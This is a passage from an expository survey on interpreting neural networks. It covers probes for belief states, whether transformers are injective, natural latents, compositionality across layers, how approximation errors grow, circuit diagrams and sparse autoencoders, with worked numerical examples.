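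So the belief in this network is usable as well as readable, though only for a limited purpose. The researchers intervened after the last layer, where the network only has to compute the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the belief and those probabilities determine each other, so the test can't distinguish a belief from a forecast of the next token. It also doesn't show that later beliefs depend on this one. The same contrast between probes appeared in the middle of a language model, Llama-2-7B. At layer 8, intervening with an ordinary probe for people's birth years had no useful effect on the decade the model predicted, but using a penalized probe cut the error roughly in half.

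*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives another reason for caution about probes. In two-layer transformers trained on processes with four hidden states, a probe recovered the beliefs with R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but it did about as well on networks of the same design with random weights. Recent tokens leave traces in the activations even without training, and the probe can compute the belief from those traces.

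The same study sorted the trained networks' activations into four groups, matched to the four hidden states, and swapped activations between inputs. When the tokens gave clear evidence of the state, a swap within a group changed the output by 0.009 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, and a swap between groups changed it by 0.236. The group label was then nearly a sufficient content. When the tokens gave little evidence, the changes were 0.001 within groups and 0.003 between them. Any swap has little effect here because the four states produce nearly the same tokens, and four labels poorly describe beliefs that differ by degree.

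### Several summaries at once, and natural text

A process may have several hidden parts, and a network could summarize each part separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and gave each of the 432 combinations of their outputs its own token. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint belief about all five can vary in 242 dimensions (3⁵ − 1), but five separate beliefs need only 10 (5 × 2). After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 percent of the variance in the activations, and the five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

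Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information if each token updates the parts independently. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. The observer then can't tell whether a token is informative about all five parts or about none, so the five beliefs become dependent. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training, and expanded later if the noise was strong. This is encouraging for explaining a model part by part, since the summary is divided into parts. However, the main evidence comes from regression and variance. Showing that later steps also treat the parts separately would require changing the subspace for one part and checking that only the forecasts for that part changed.

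Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While the model Gemma-2-2B wrote text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions at each token, with the direction moving at random around a ring. A probe could read a belief about the current direction from a small transformer trained on this text, with R² = 0.49. The probe picked the right direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer. For a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, R² was 0.41. Most of what the probe read therefore came from evidence in the text, and only a little from the network having learned the ring. Jerpelea did no causal experiments.

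In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its forecasts came to match the curve's mean and spread. As the mean changed, the activations moved along a curved path. Moving an activation in a straight line from the region for a mean of 300 towards the region for 700 produced forecasts centred on 500 that were much too wide. Following the curved path kept the spread closer to its correct value. The activations evidently affect the forecast, but a single straight direction is a poor content map for the mean.

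They also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The forecast soon centred on 700, although the average of the whole list would still be below 400 after 300 more numbers. The count, mean and spread of the whole list are sufficient for forecasting a source that never changes, but the model's forecasts suit a source that may change, for which the order of the numbers matters.

The evidence is weakest when researchers did not choose the hidden variable themselves. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations form a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs would. Five of 13 candidates passed a test that required the mixture of features to predict the next tokens better than any single feature. One of the five, apparently about grammatical person, also scored highest for steering the text, at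 0.42. But a randomly assembled group scored 0.36, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### Why the whole prompt may still be there

If a network kept only a minimal summary, HHT and THH would lead to the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens in standard transformers that generate text from left to right. With probability one, the map from prompts, up to some maximum length, to the vector at the last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors. The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of ordinary training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

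The researchers prove this by taking two different prompts and treating the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of zero volume, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that training preserves the result, because a training step can't map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the conclusion holds for all of them at once.

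There are exceptions, such as when two tokens have exactly the same embedding. Rounding also breaks the assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with identical last-token vectors at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. It also found that the hardest prompts to tell apart become even harder to tell apart in longer contexts.

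Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, far above their threshold of one millionth for treating two vectors as the same. They also built an algorithm that recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until the activation matches, so it needs a layer's vectors at every position. Recovering the prompt efficiently from the last vector alone is still an open problem.

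Even when a network's map from histories to activations is injective, later computation may depend only on a simple summary of the history. Imagine a network that stores 0.600110 after HHT and 0.600011 after THH, where the last three digits record the tosses. The two numbers differ, so the history can be recovered, but a next step that uses only the first two decimals gets 0.60 both times. "The chance of heads is 0.60" is then a sufficient description for that step, even though the activation also records the tosses. Something similar happened in the Mess3 network, where the belief could be read from nearly constant directions that had almost no effect on the output.

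The claim that a vector in a transformer contains everything needed for the answer is therefore very weak. If the vector identifies the prompt, it also determines the answer to any question about the prompt, including whether the first toss was heads. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing. By the same reasoning, a powerful enough probe can succeed on almost anything.

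### Natural latents

A network's summary might also use different variables from ours. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when one set of variables must be translatable into another. A latent is a variable that a model includes but nobody observes directly, such as a coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell consider two observed things, X1 and X2, and state two conditions.

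- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. If X1 and X2 are two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same coin, its bias meets this condition, because once we know the bias, one batch tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** X1 alone determines the latent, and so does X2 alone. The side that the coin favours comes close, since either batch will usually reveal it.

Mediation here, like sufficiency, is a condition on probabilities and involves no interventions. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent over two separate regions of the gas. The temperature can be inferred from either region, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in the two regions are nearly independent.

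The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose instead that the redundant variable could still take two values after we fix the mediator. Since X1 and X2 each determine which value it has, learning X1 would tell us something about X2. But X1 and X2 are independent given the mediator, so fixing the mediator must leave only one possible value.

The theorem also applies to a text cut in half. Conditioning on a belief state after the first half makes the two halves independent, at least for an ideal predictor. Either half alone shows which language the text is in, so any summary of the first half that is good enough to predict the second must determine the language. The belief state is usually not natural, because the second half doesn't reveal exactly what an observer believed after the first.

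When the conditions hold only approximately, the mediator leaves some uncertainty about the redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss, and prove that it is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

For the two batches of tosses, the mediation error is 0. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about which side came up more often in one batch, given the other batch, and it averages 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits. As with approximate abstraction, the average hides a hard case, in which the bias is close to 1/2 and nearly a full bit of uncertainty remains. The bound also gets worse as the number of observed pieces grows, so the authors recommend grouping 1,000 rolls of a die into two halves rather than treating each roll separately.

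For translation, suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, because his is a mediator and hers is redundant. Redundancy is necessary for this guarantee because Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since X2 provides no further information about X1 once X1 is known. He could also use X2 for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

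If we are Alice and an AI model is Bob, any natural latent among our concepts must be a function of the model's variables. However, the function could be very complicated, and the theorem doesn't show where those variables are among the model's activations. If a vector preserves the whole prompt, any fact about the prompt is a function of that vector even without the theorem, so the guarantee is more informative for a model that has compressed its input. The guarantee also requires the model's predictions about X1 and X2 to match ours. The proof allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about those predictions.

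Wentworth and Lorell also stress that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some fact can be determined with certainty from X1 alone and from X2 alone, and X1 and X2 are independent given that fact. Two single tosses of a coin of unknown bias have no such fact, because they are independent given the bias but one toss doesn't reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate and describe their conditions as a first step. Even when natural latents exist, two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

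## Whether local meanings add up across layers

Explaining a model part by part requires content maps in which the contents at each layer determine the contents at the next, all the way to the output. Philosophers of language apply the same requirement to words and sentences through the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

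The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan thought that a sentence signifies the sum of what its non-logical words signify. In *Compositionality*, Pagin and Westerståhl point out that "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" would then mean the same. Modern versions of the principle of compositionality therefore allow any function of the parts' meanings, not only a sum.

### Replacing a part by a synonym

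Pagin and Westerståhl give two exact versions. In the function version, every rule of grammar has a matching operation on meanings. If a rule joins the parts u and v, the operation r gives the meaning of the result:

meaning(u joined to v) = r(meaning(u), meaning(v)).

In the substitution version, replacing a part with another that has the same meaning doesn't change the meaning of the whole. If "big" and "large" mean the same thing, so do "a big dog" and "a large dog".

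The two versions are equivalent as long as every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. If r exists, replacing a part with a synonym leaves r's inputs unchanged, so the result is the same. If substitution always works, we can construct r. For any two meanings, we pick expressions that have them, join the expressions and take the meaning of the result. Because substitution works, we get the same result whichever expressions we pick.

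We used the same construction to find the function k that takes contents to outputs. To apply it at every step of a network, let gᵢ be the computation that turns the state at layer i into the state at layer i + 1, and let tᵢ be the content map at layer i. The contents compose if, for all states z and z′ that can occur at layer i,

tᵢ(z) = tᵢ(z′) implies tᵢ₊₁(gᵢ(z)) = tᵢ₊₁(gᵢ(z′)).

Two states with the same content at one layer then lead to states with the same content at the next. This is mediation by content, with the next layer's content as the output. Each layer has a function kᵢ that maps its content to the next layer's content, and we can chain these functions. If the run starts in state z, the content three layers later is k₂(k₁(k₀(t₀(z)))), which we can compute without knowing the exact activations in between.

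The content at each layer can determine the final answer without determining the content at the next layer, and in that case the descriptions don't form a chain. In the small equality network, a and b are the differences within the two pairs, and "both pairs unequal" determines the verdict as long as neither difference is more than 199 times the other. Suppose we describe the next layer more finely, as "both pairs unequal, first difference larger". That content also determines the verdict, but the earlier content doesn't determine it, because "both pairs unequal" covers both a = 3, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 3, and the first difference is larger only in the first case.

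### When the meaning of the whole depends on how a part was built

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) distinguishes local from global compositionality. Under the local principle, an expression's meaning depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and how they are combined. Under the global principle, it can depend on the expression's entire structure, down to the individual words.

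The difference between the local and global principles matters if, for example, the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. All tautologies then have the same meaning, since they are true in every situation. But Rudolf may believe one tautology and not another, so "Rudolf believes that ..." can change meaning when we swap them. This breaks the local principle, but the global principle can still hold because the two tautologies differ in their words or structure.

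A later layer of a network can use a representation without its history only under the local principle. Under the global principle, an explanation of a later layer may have to include how earlier layers arrived at the content. Pagin and Westerståhl describe the extreme case for language, where a complex expression's meaning depends only on its single words and its entire construction. Speakers would have to learn the significance of infinitely many complex constructions one by one. Similarly, a researcher would need a separate explanation of the later layers for each way of producing the same content.

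Pagin and Westerståhl also describe a looser scheme, in which the operation that combines meanings receives the expressions as well as their meanings. This corresponds to a bypass. Substitution can then fail, since replacing a word with a synonym changes one of the operation's inputs. If the operation can be any function, every assignment of meanings fits the scheme. So we can always explain a layer in terms of the contents plus the original input, and we learn nothing about the model from the fact that such an explanation exists.

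Even the local principle is easy to satisfy if we can choose the meanings freely. It holds if all expressions have the same meaning, and also if no two expressions share a meaning, because then there are no synonyms to swap. The exact vectors in a transformer nearly always differ between prompts, so treating each distinct vector as a separate meaning makes the model trivially compositional.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trick, due to Wlodek Zadrozny, that replaces each meaning with a function from which we can recover the original. The functions are chosen so that they always compose. Theo Janssen proved a similar result for changes to the grammar instead of the meanings. The encyclopedia objects to Zadrozny's trick because someone could know all the new "meanings" without knowing what any expression means. The same objection applies to arbitrarily complicated content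 maps. Compositionality supports an explanation only if we have independent reasons for our choice of parts and contents.

### Checking one component at a time

Two recent accounts state these conditions in category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes that connect to each other. Both draw a model as a diagram in which boxes are processes and wires carry each box's result to other boxes.

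In their component-level condition, Lorenz and Tull require the equation of causal abstraction to hold for each box of the simple model and the piece of the detailed model that implements it. They prove that it then holds for every diagram built from those boxes. For two layers in a row, the argument is a single line:

t₂(g₁(g₀(z))) = k₁(t₁(g₀(z))) = k₁(k₀(t₀(z))).

Each equals sign uses the condition for one layer, and longer chains work the same way. Lorenz and Tull also prove that abstractions can be stacked. If a model of features is an abstraction of the neurons, and an algorithm is an abstraction of the features, then the algorithm is an abstraction of the neurons.

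In one example, 99 people vote on a petition after seeing advertisements. The simple model divides them into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the total exceeds 49. If 20 people in a group vote yes, the result doesn't depend on which 20. The rule for each group's count and the rule for the result each match a different part of the detailed model, so we can check them separately.

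The main theorem gives the condition under which an ordinary constructive abstraction, which compares only the results of interventions, also holds component by component. For models without randomness, such as most neural networks, the condition concerns how the parts are connected. For any two different variables X and Y in the simple model, every path in the detailed model from the parts that represent X to the parts that represent Y must pass through the parts that represent Y's direct causes.

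An abstraction can fail this condition even when every intervention gives the right result. Suppose a network represents B2, the verdict on the second pair, with two neurons, and one of them also receives a trace of B1 that all later layers ignore. The simple model predicts every outcome correctly, but it lacks the network's arrow from B1 to B2. Skip connections give early components many such routes to later ones, so a strict reading of the wiring will often rule out component-level abstraction in a transformer. We would first have to show that the extra routes have no effect and remove them from the diagram. The theorem also takes the match between variables and parts of the network as given, and its equations are exact.

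### Explanations that rebuild each component

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) allow for approximation. They require two ways of explaining a component to agree. One explains the component as part of the diagram, and the other explains the function it computes. If we label an attention head "copies names" because of where it sits, we must reach the same label by examining its computation. Two components that compute the same function therefore can't have different explanations.

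Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, since we could consistently label every component "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require compositional faithfulness, which means that we can rebuild each component's function from its explanation to within a tolerance ε.

The preferred explanation is the shortest faithful one. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of the boxes, and to translate the boxes into human terms. In the worked example, a linear classifier uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its colour. Each weight adds 8 bits, and each box or wire adds 16.

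| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table of weights | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| A shared first step that feeds both the animal part and the colour part | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, without the connection from the shared step to the colour part | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

The last description is the shortest and also shows that the classifier computes the colour separately from the animal. Removing the connection changes nothing in this example because the learned weights already separate the two tasks.

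Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total length, including the translation, is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. A new description of the same model lowers this limit if it removes more bits from the boxes and wires than it adds to the translation. This follows from adding up the lengths, but the length of the translation depends on the reader, so nobody can calculate it from the model alone. They also prove that shorter descriptions are always at least as good overall, but only for a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. The theorem assumes we have such a code, and finding one for large networks is the hard part and may not be possible.

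They also state that rebuilding every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the tolerance is zero, but with any larger tolerance, recovery depends on what later layers do to the errors.

### How small errors grow

Suppose we replace each layer by a simplified version based on our explanation, and each replacement is wrong by at most e. Suppose also that a layer can stretch differences by a factor of at most L, so that two inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most L × d apart. After one layer, the error is at most e. The next layer can stretch this to Le, and its replacement adds up to e more. After n layers, the total error is at most

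e(1 + L + L² + ... + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With e = 0.01, the limits are:

| Stretch per layer (L) | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 66.5 |

The same error per layer can therefore have a negligible or a severe effect. These figures are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. At L = 1, ten errors of 0.01 in unrelated directions would typically add up to about 0.03, rather than the worst-case 0.10.

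The bound also requires the right kind of measurement. Let g be a layer of the model and k its replacement. Let z be the state in an ordinary run, and let ẑ be the slightly wrong state that the earlier replacements have produced. The new error is at most

|g(z) − g(ẑ)| + |g(ẑ) − k(ẑ)|.

The first term is the old error, stretched by at most a factor of L. The second term is the replacement's own error at the altered state ẑ. But researchers usually measure this error at z, on ordinary activations, where the replacement may be much more accurate.

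For example, suppose two layers each pass on a number unchanged, so L = 1, and ordinary activations lie between 0 and 1. The first replacement adds 0.01. The second is exact between 0 and 1 but returns 0 for anything larger. On ordinary activations, their errors are at most 0.01 and 0, so the total should be at most 0.01. But if the input is 1, the first replacement gives 1.01 and the second then returns 0, an error of 1.

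We can use errors measured on ordinary activations if L instead limits how much the replacements stretch differences. In the example, the second replacement turns a difference of 0.01 into 1, so its L is at least 100. We would then need to know how the replacement behaves on altered states, which the ordinary measurements don't cover.

This problem is smaller for explanations that use labels such as "equal" and "unequal" instead of numbers. If each step predicts the next label correctly in 99 percent of ordinary runs, a chain of ten steps gives a wrong final label in at most 10 percent of them. This bound holds because, as long as every label so far is right, the next step starts from the same label it would have had in an ordinary run. The bound applies only to runs without interventions.

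Researchers encounter these altered states when they replace several layers. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) compares ways of replacing a network's layers one by one. Fitting each new layer separately, on the original network's activations, keeps errors from passing between layers during training. But when the new layers run together, each receives inputs that differ from those it was fitted on. An alternative is to adjust all the earlier replacements whenever a new one is added.

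In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced activations at four layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. With standard autoencoders, replacing all four layers at once did far less damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone, especially when each autoencoder could use only a few directions. One likely reason is that the layers carry much of the same information, so losing it a second time adds little damage.

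Poduval and colleagues then trained each later autoencoder only on what a linear prediction from the earlier layer had missed. With at least 80 directions per activation, the joint damage was much closer to the sum of the single-layer damages. Errors in a real model can therefore add up to less than the single-layer tests suggest, but for standard autoencoders those tests predicted the joint result poorly.

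Some methods make an explanation match the model exactly by adding a correction at each layer for whatever the explanation missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that these corrections may contain computation the explanation leaves out, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is complete.

### Why causal dependence need not chain

X can affect Z, and Z can affect Y, without X affecting Y, even when every step is exact. For example, let X and W be inputs that are each 0 or 1, let Z = X + 2W, and let Y be 1 if Z is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. With W fixed, changing X changes Z, and some changes in Z change Y. But Y always equals W, so X has no effect on Y.

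| X | W | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Changing X always changes Z, and changing Z from 1 to 2 changes Y. But changing X never changes Y, because it only moves Z between values that give the same Y. Z mediates completely, since X has no path to Y that bypasses it, but Y depends on a part of Z's content that X doesn't affect.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a different kind of case, from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the hiker would also have lived without the boulder, so the hiker's survival doesn't depend on it. This case has a bypass, since the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as causing the hiker to duck, and the two effects cancel.

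Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that dependence carries through from X to Y. X must be able to produce every value of Z, and every causal path from X to Y must go through Z. The numerical example fails the first condition because W determines whether Z is below 2, so X can't produce every value of Z. The hiker example fails the second because one causal path from the boulder to survival doesn't go through ducking.

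Mueller argues that single neurons, attention heads and features will rarely meet these conditions. Many other components affect each one, and the number of paths around it grows exponentially with the number of layers between X and Y. The whole residual stream, across all token positions, would be a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret.

These cases are consistent with compositionality. In the numerical example, joining the two rules correctly gives Y = W. An explanation can be chained if it records what each step computes, but not if it records only which parts affect which.

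A circuit is the part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour, and they usually draw it as a diagram of arrows. Two arrows in a row don't establish that the first component affects the output. Mueller recommends reading each arrow as a claim about its two ends only, unless the component where two arrows meet is a bottleneck.

Researchers who keep only components with a measurable effect on the output will leave out some that help to build an important intermediate result. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, which can predict "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no arrows led into it, so the diagram didn't show where the feature came from.

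Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This search revealed a chain from layer-0 features for particular numbers to layer-1 features for sequences of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing sequences. It also showed that the feature responds mainly to numbers, not to sequences in general.

The search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations. These probably reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts. Keeping every local dependence would make the diagram too large to read. Mueller suggests using more varied texts, so that components that matter for only a few inputs drop out.

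A neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output itself. Mueller makes this point in reply to the objection that these all-or-nothing examples don't apply to neural networks, where effects are matters of degree. Researchers also usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns a matter of degree back into a yes-or-no decision.

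### Whether understandable parts make an understandable whole

John Wentworth argues that we can understand every part of a system, and how the parts connect, without understanding the system as a whole. An engineer can know how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network, and still not know what happens inside the trained network.

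Some researchers hope to divide networks into thousands of small circuits and have people explain them one at a time. Wentworth argues that combining the explanations becomes a larger part of the problem as the number of circuits grows. With 10,000 circuits, about 50 million pairs might interact.

Compositionality still holds here, because the transistors determine what the network computes. It requires only that some function maps the parts to the whole, and that function may be far too long for anyone to follow. Pagin and Westerståhl discuss stronger versions for language, in which the operations on meanings must be computable or even easy to compute. Gauderis and colleagues similarly include the wiring in the length of an explanation, because splitting a model into ever simpler boxes doesn't make it easier to understand if the diagram that connects them grows exponentially.

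People who favour dividing up the work accept that understandable parts don't guarantee an understandable whole, but they reply that engineers can choose combinations that stay understandable. A processor contains billions of transistors, but its designers can think about logic gates that take in and give out 0s and 1s, then about adders, and then about instructions. Engineers designed each level so that a short description of it is enough for building the next. Each gate also corrects small errors by pushing its output voltage back towards the level for 0 or 1, so the errors don't build up as they do when L is above 1.

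Some critics doubt that we understand even these engineered systems well enough to guarantee how they will behave. Others accept the reply but worry that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret may be much easier to build. Also, unlike with a processor, no engineer chose what a trained network's layers pass to one another, so the reply applies only where training happens to have produced contents that are sufficient for the next step and short enough to state.

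## Whether one layer's activations can be interpreted on their own

A later layer needs only the activations it receives, but an observer also wants to know what they represent. Geiger and colleagues take their three conditions for representation from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Activations must carry information about a property of the input (Information), the model must use that information (Use), and it must be possible for an activation to represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation).

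### What each criterion makes us look at

The information that activations carry about a property of the input depends on the upstream computation, which links inputs to activations. Harding measures this information in bits, as the uncertainty about the property before we see the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A property that holds for half of the inputs starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a probe's average loss on new inputs is 0.2 bits, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.2 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. Deleting all the later layers would not change the probe's loss.

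Information in this sense is a property of the pattern of activations across many inputs, so a single activation carries none on its own. To read even one vector, we need a decoding rule learned from other vectors.

Whether a model uses the information in an activation depends on the later computation. Harding tests for use by removing the information from the activation, leaving everything else in it unchanged, and checking whether the model does its task worse. Suppose BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If the preference disappears when we erase the information about grammatical number, the model seems to have been using that information. But the erasure may also have damaged information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which could explain the result too.

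Another difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. Harding counts an intervention as removing the information only if it makes every plausible probe less certain. A probe is plausible only if it resembles the later layers, for example by being linear when they are. The choice of probe matters a great deal in practice. In the Mess3 network, the ordinary regression probe recovered the beliefs most accurately, but it used directions that had almost no effect on the output.

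Whether an activation misrepresents the input depends on both the input and the later layers. An activation misrepresents a singular noun as plural if the later layers treat it as a sign of a plural and correcting it would improve the output. Geiger and colleagues point out that whether something counts as misrepresentation also depends on which algorithm we attribute to the network. Suppose a network follows the equality circuit except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. We can say that it misrepresents that pair, or that it correctly follows a slightly different algorithm in which that pair counts as equal. They think the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation if it predicts more.

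*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the Misrepresentation criterion. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so accuracy alone doesn't explain success. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to one task, whereas having a map should help explain trips between any two points in the city.

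It agrees, however, that a representation must play a causal role in behaviour. A paper map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver's route doesn't depend on that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink. A layer's activations can likewise carry plenty of information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

### Two circuits with the same activations

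Information and Use can differ greatly, as in the alternative equality circuit that Geiger and colleagues call M*. In M*, D1 encodes whether the first pair is equal, and D2 encodes the final answer, which the output copies.

| Inputs | B1, B2 in the original circuit | D1, D2 in M* |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs equal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first pair equal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Only the last pair equal | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
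| Both pairs unequal | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Each row covers four of the sixteen inputs. If we record the two middle values for every input but not the inputs themselves, both circuits produce the same data, with each combination of 0 and 1 appearing four times. A method that uses only these activations can't distinguish the circuits.

Given the inputs, we can tell from either circuit whether the last pair is equal, using the value of B2 in the original and whether D1 and D2 match in M*. But when all four inputs are 1, changing B2 to 0 changes the original circuit's output from 1 to 0. Changing D1 to 0 in M* changes our reading of the last pair to "unequal", but the output stays at 1 because it depends only on D2.

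Even "the first pair is equal" has no ordinary location in M*. D1 records it, but nothing later uses D1. The output uses D2, which can be 1 whether or not the first pair is equal. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that a set of points in a neural network's state space could carry a content. Geiger and colleagues argue that this can't work for M*, where the carrier has to be an operation on the circuit that sets D1 to 1 and makes D2 compare only A3 and A4.

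If the first pair is equal, this operation changes nothing, whatever the last pair is. In that sense, the circuit represents the first pair as equal. The operation for "unequal" sets D1 to 0 and makes D2 equal to 1 only when A3 and A4 differ. A recording of the activations can't contain either operation, because both replace the rule that computes D2.

### Structure in the data that the model never uses

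Much research on language models nonetheless starts from activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a layer's activations with a long list of features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. For an activation x, the encoder computes feature values f and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

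f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty that keeps most features at 0. The penalty is there because, according to *Position* (2025), a whole dataset covers many concepts but a single sentence contains only a few. This training does not depend on the later layers.

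In 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research argued that methods that interpret one layer's activations on their own are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. That is, these methods are likely to find statistical patterns in the layer rather than the variables that the model's computations use.

In one of their examples, a model takes two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but doesn't use this fact. As a simple case, let y always equal x² and let the model output x + y. The activations form a parabola, and a sparse autoencoder could assign a separate feature to each short stretch of it. These features would describe the data well, but the model would add any other pair of numbers in the same way.

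Steering is a commonly suggested way to check a feature, but it may not show whether the model uses the curve. It means changing the activation along the feature's direction and watching the output. In this case, moving from (2, 4) to (3, 9) along the parabola changes the output from 6 to 12, so the feature for that stretch appears to matter. Moving from (2, 4) to (3, 3), which is off the parabola, leaves the output at 6. Only the second experiment suggests that the model ignores the curve, and we would have to suspect this already to think of trying it.

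Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that steering gives some evidence, but they object that we often don't know what effect the true feature should have, and that a direction close to the true one will pass the same test. In another of their examples, an autoencoder covers a curve with 500 features, while the model covers it with 100 directions, spaced more finely where its computations need more detail. Some of the autoencoder's features would roughly match some of the model's directions, but most would not.

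### Two factors or four combinations

Suppose a layer represents four kinds of object: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model's features are red, blue, square and circle. A sparse autoencoder with four features could learn those or the four combinations. Either set can be used to reconstruct every activation exactly.

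The sparsity penalty is lower when features represent combinations, such as "red square", because each object then activates one feature instead of two. This also holds if the penalty is the sum of the feature values. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, their sum has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41 for the combined feature and 2 for the two separate ones.

When more features are active at once, the autoencoder can instead represent the factors separately. Three active colours and three active shapes, for example, give nine active combinations but only six active factors. Chughtai and Bushnaq use cases like this to show that the autoencoder uses whichever description has fewer active features, rather than always using combinations. The later layers may use the other description.

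The choice of features matters for compositionality. If the features are combinations of color and shape, a later rule that responds to red needs a connection from each red combination. It needs two connections here and would need ten if there were ten shapes. An explanation built from those ten connections would present a single rule as ten separate rules.

Critics of this argument have suggested looking for the factors in the activations. For example, the activations for a red square and a red circle differ by the same vector as those for a blue square and a blue circle, which suggests that colour and shape are separate. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that this shows only that the structure is there, not that the model uses it. Similarly, the last pair's verdict in M* can be read from the activations but is not used.

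Other critics think the question has no deep answer. They argue that adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of "red", so we can recover either description from the other, and that it is already valuable to know that a layer represents red and square. Bushnaq responds that the individual neurons also describe the activations completely, and more exactly than any autoencoder. We could in principle recover every feature from the neurons by studying the later computation, but a decomposition was supposed to find those features for us.

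### Directions left over from an approximation

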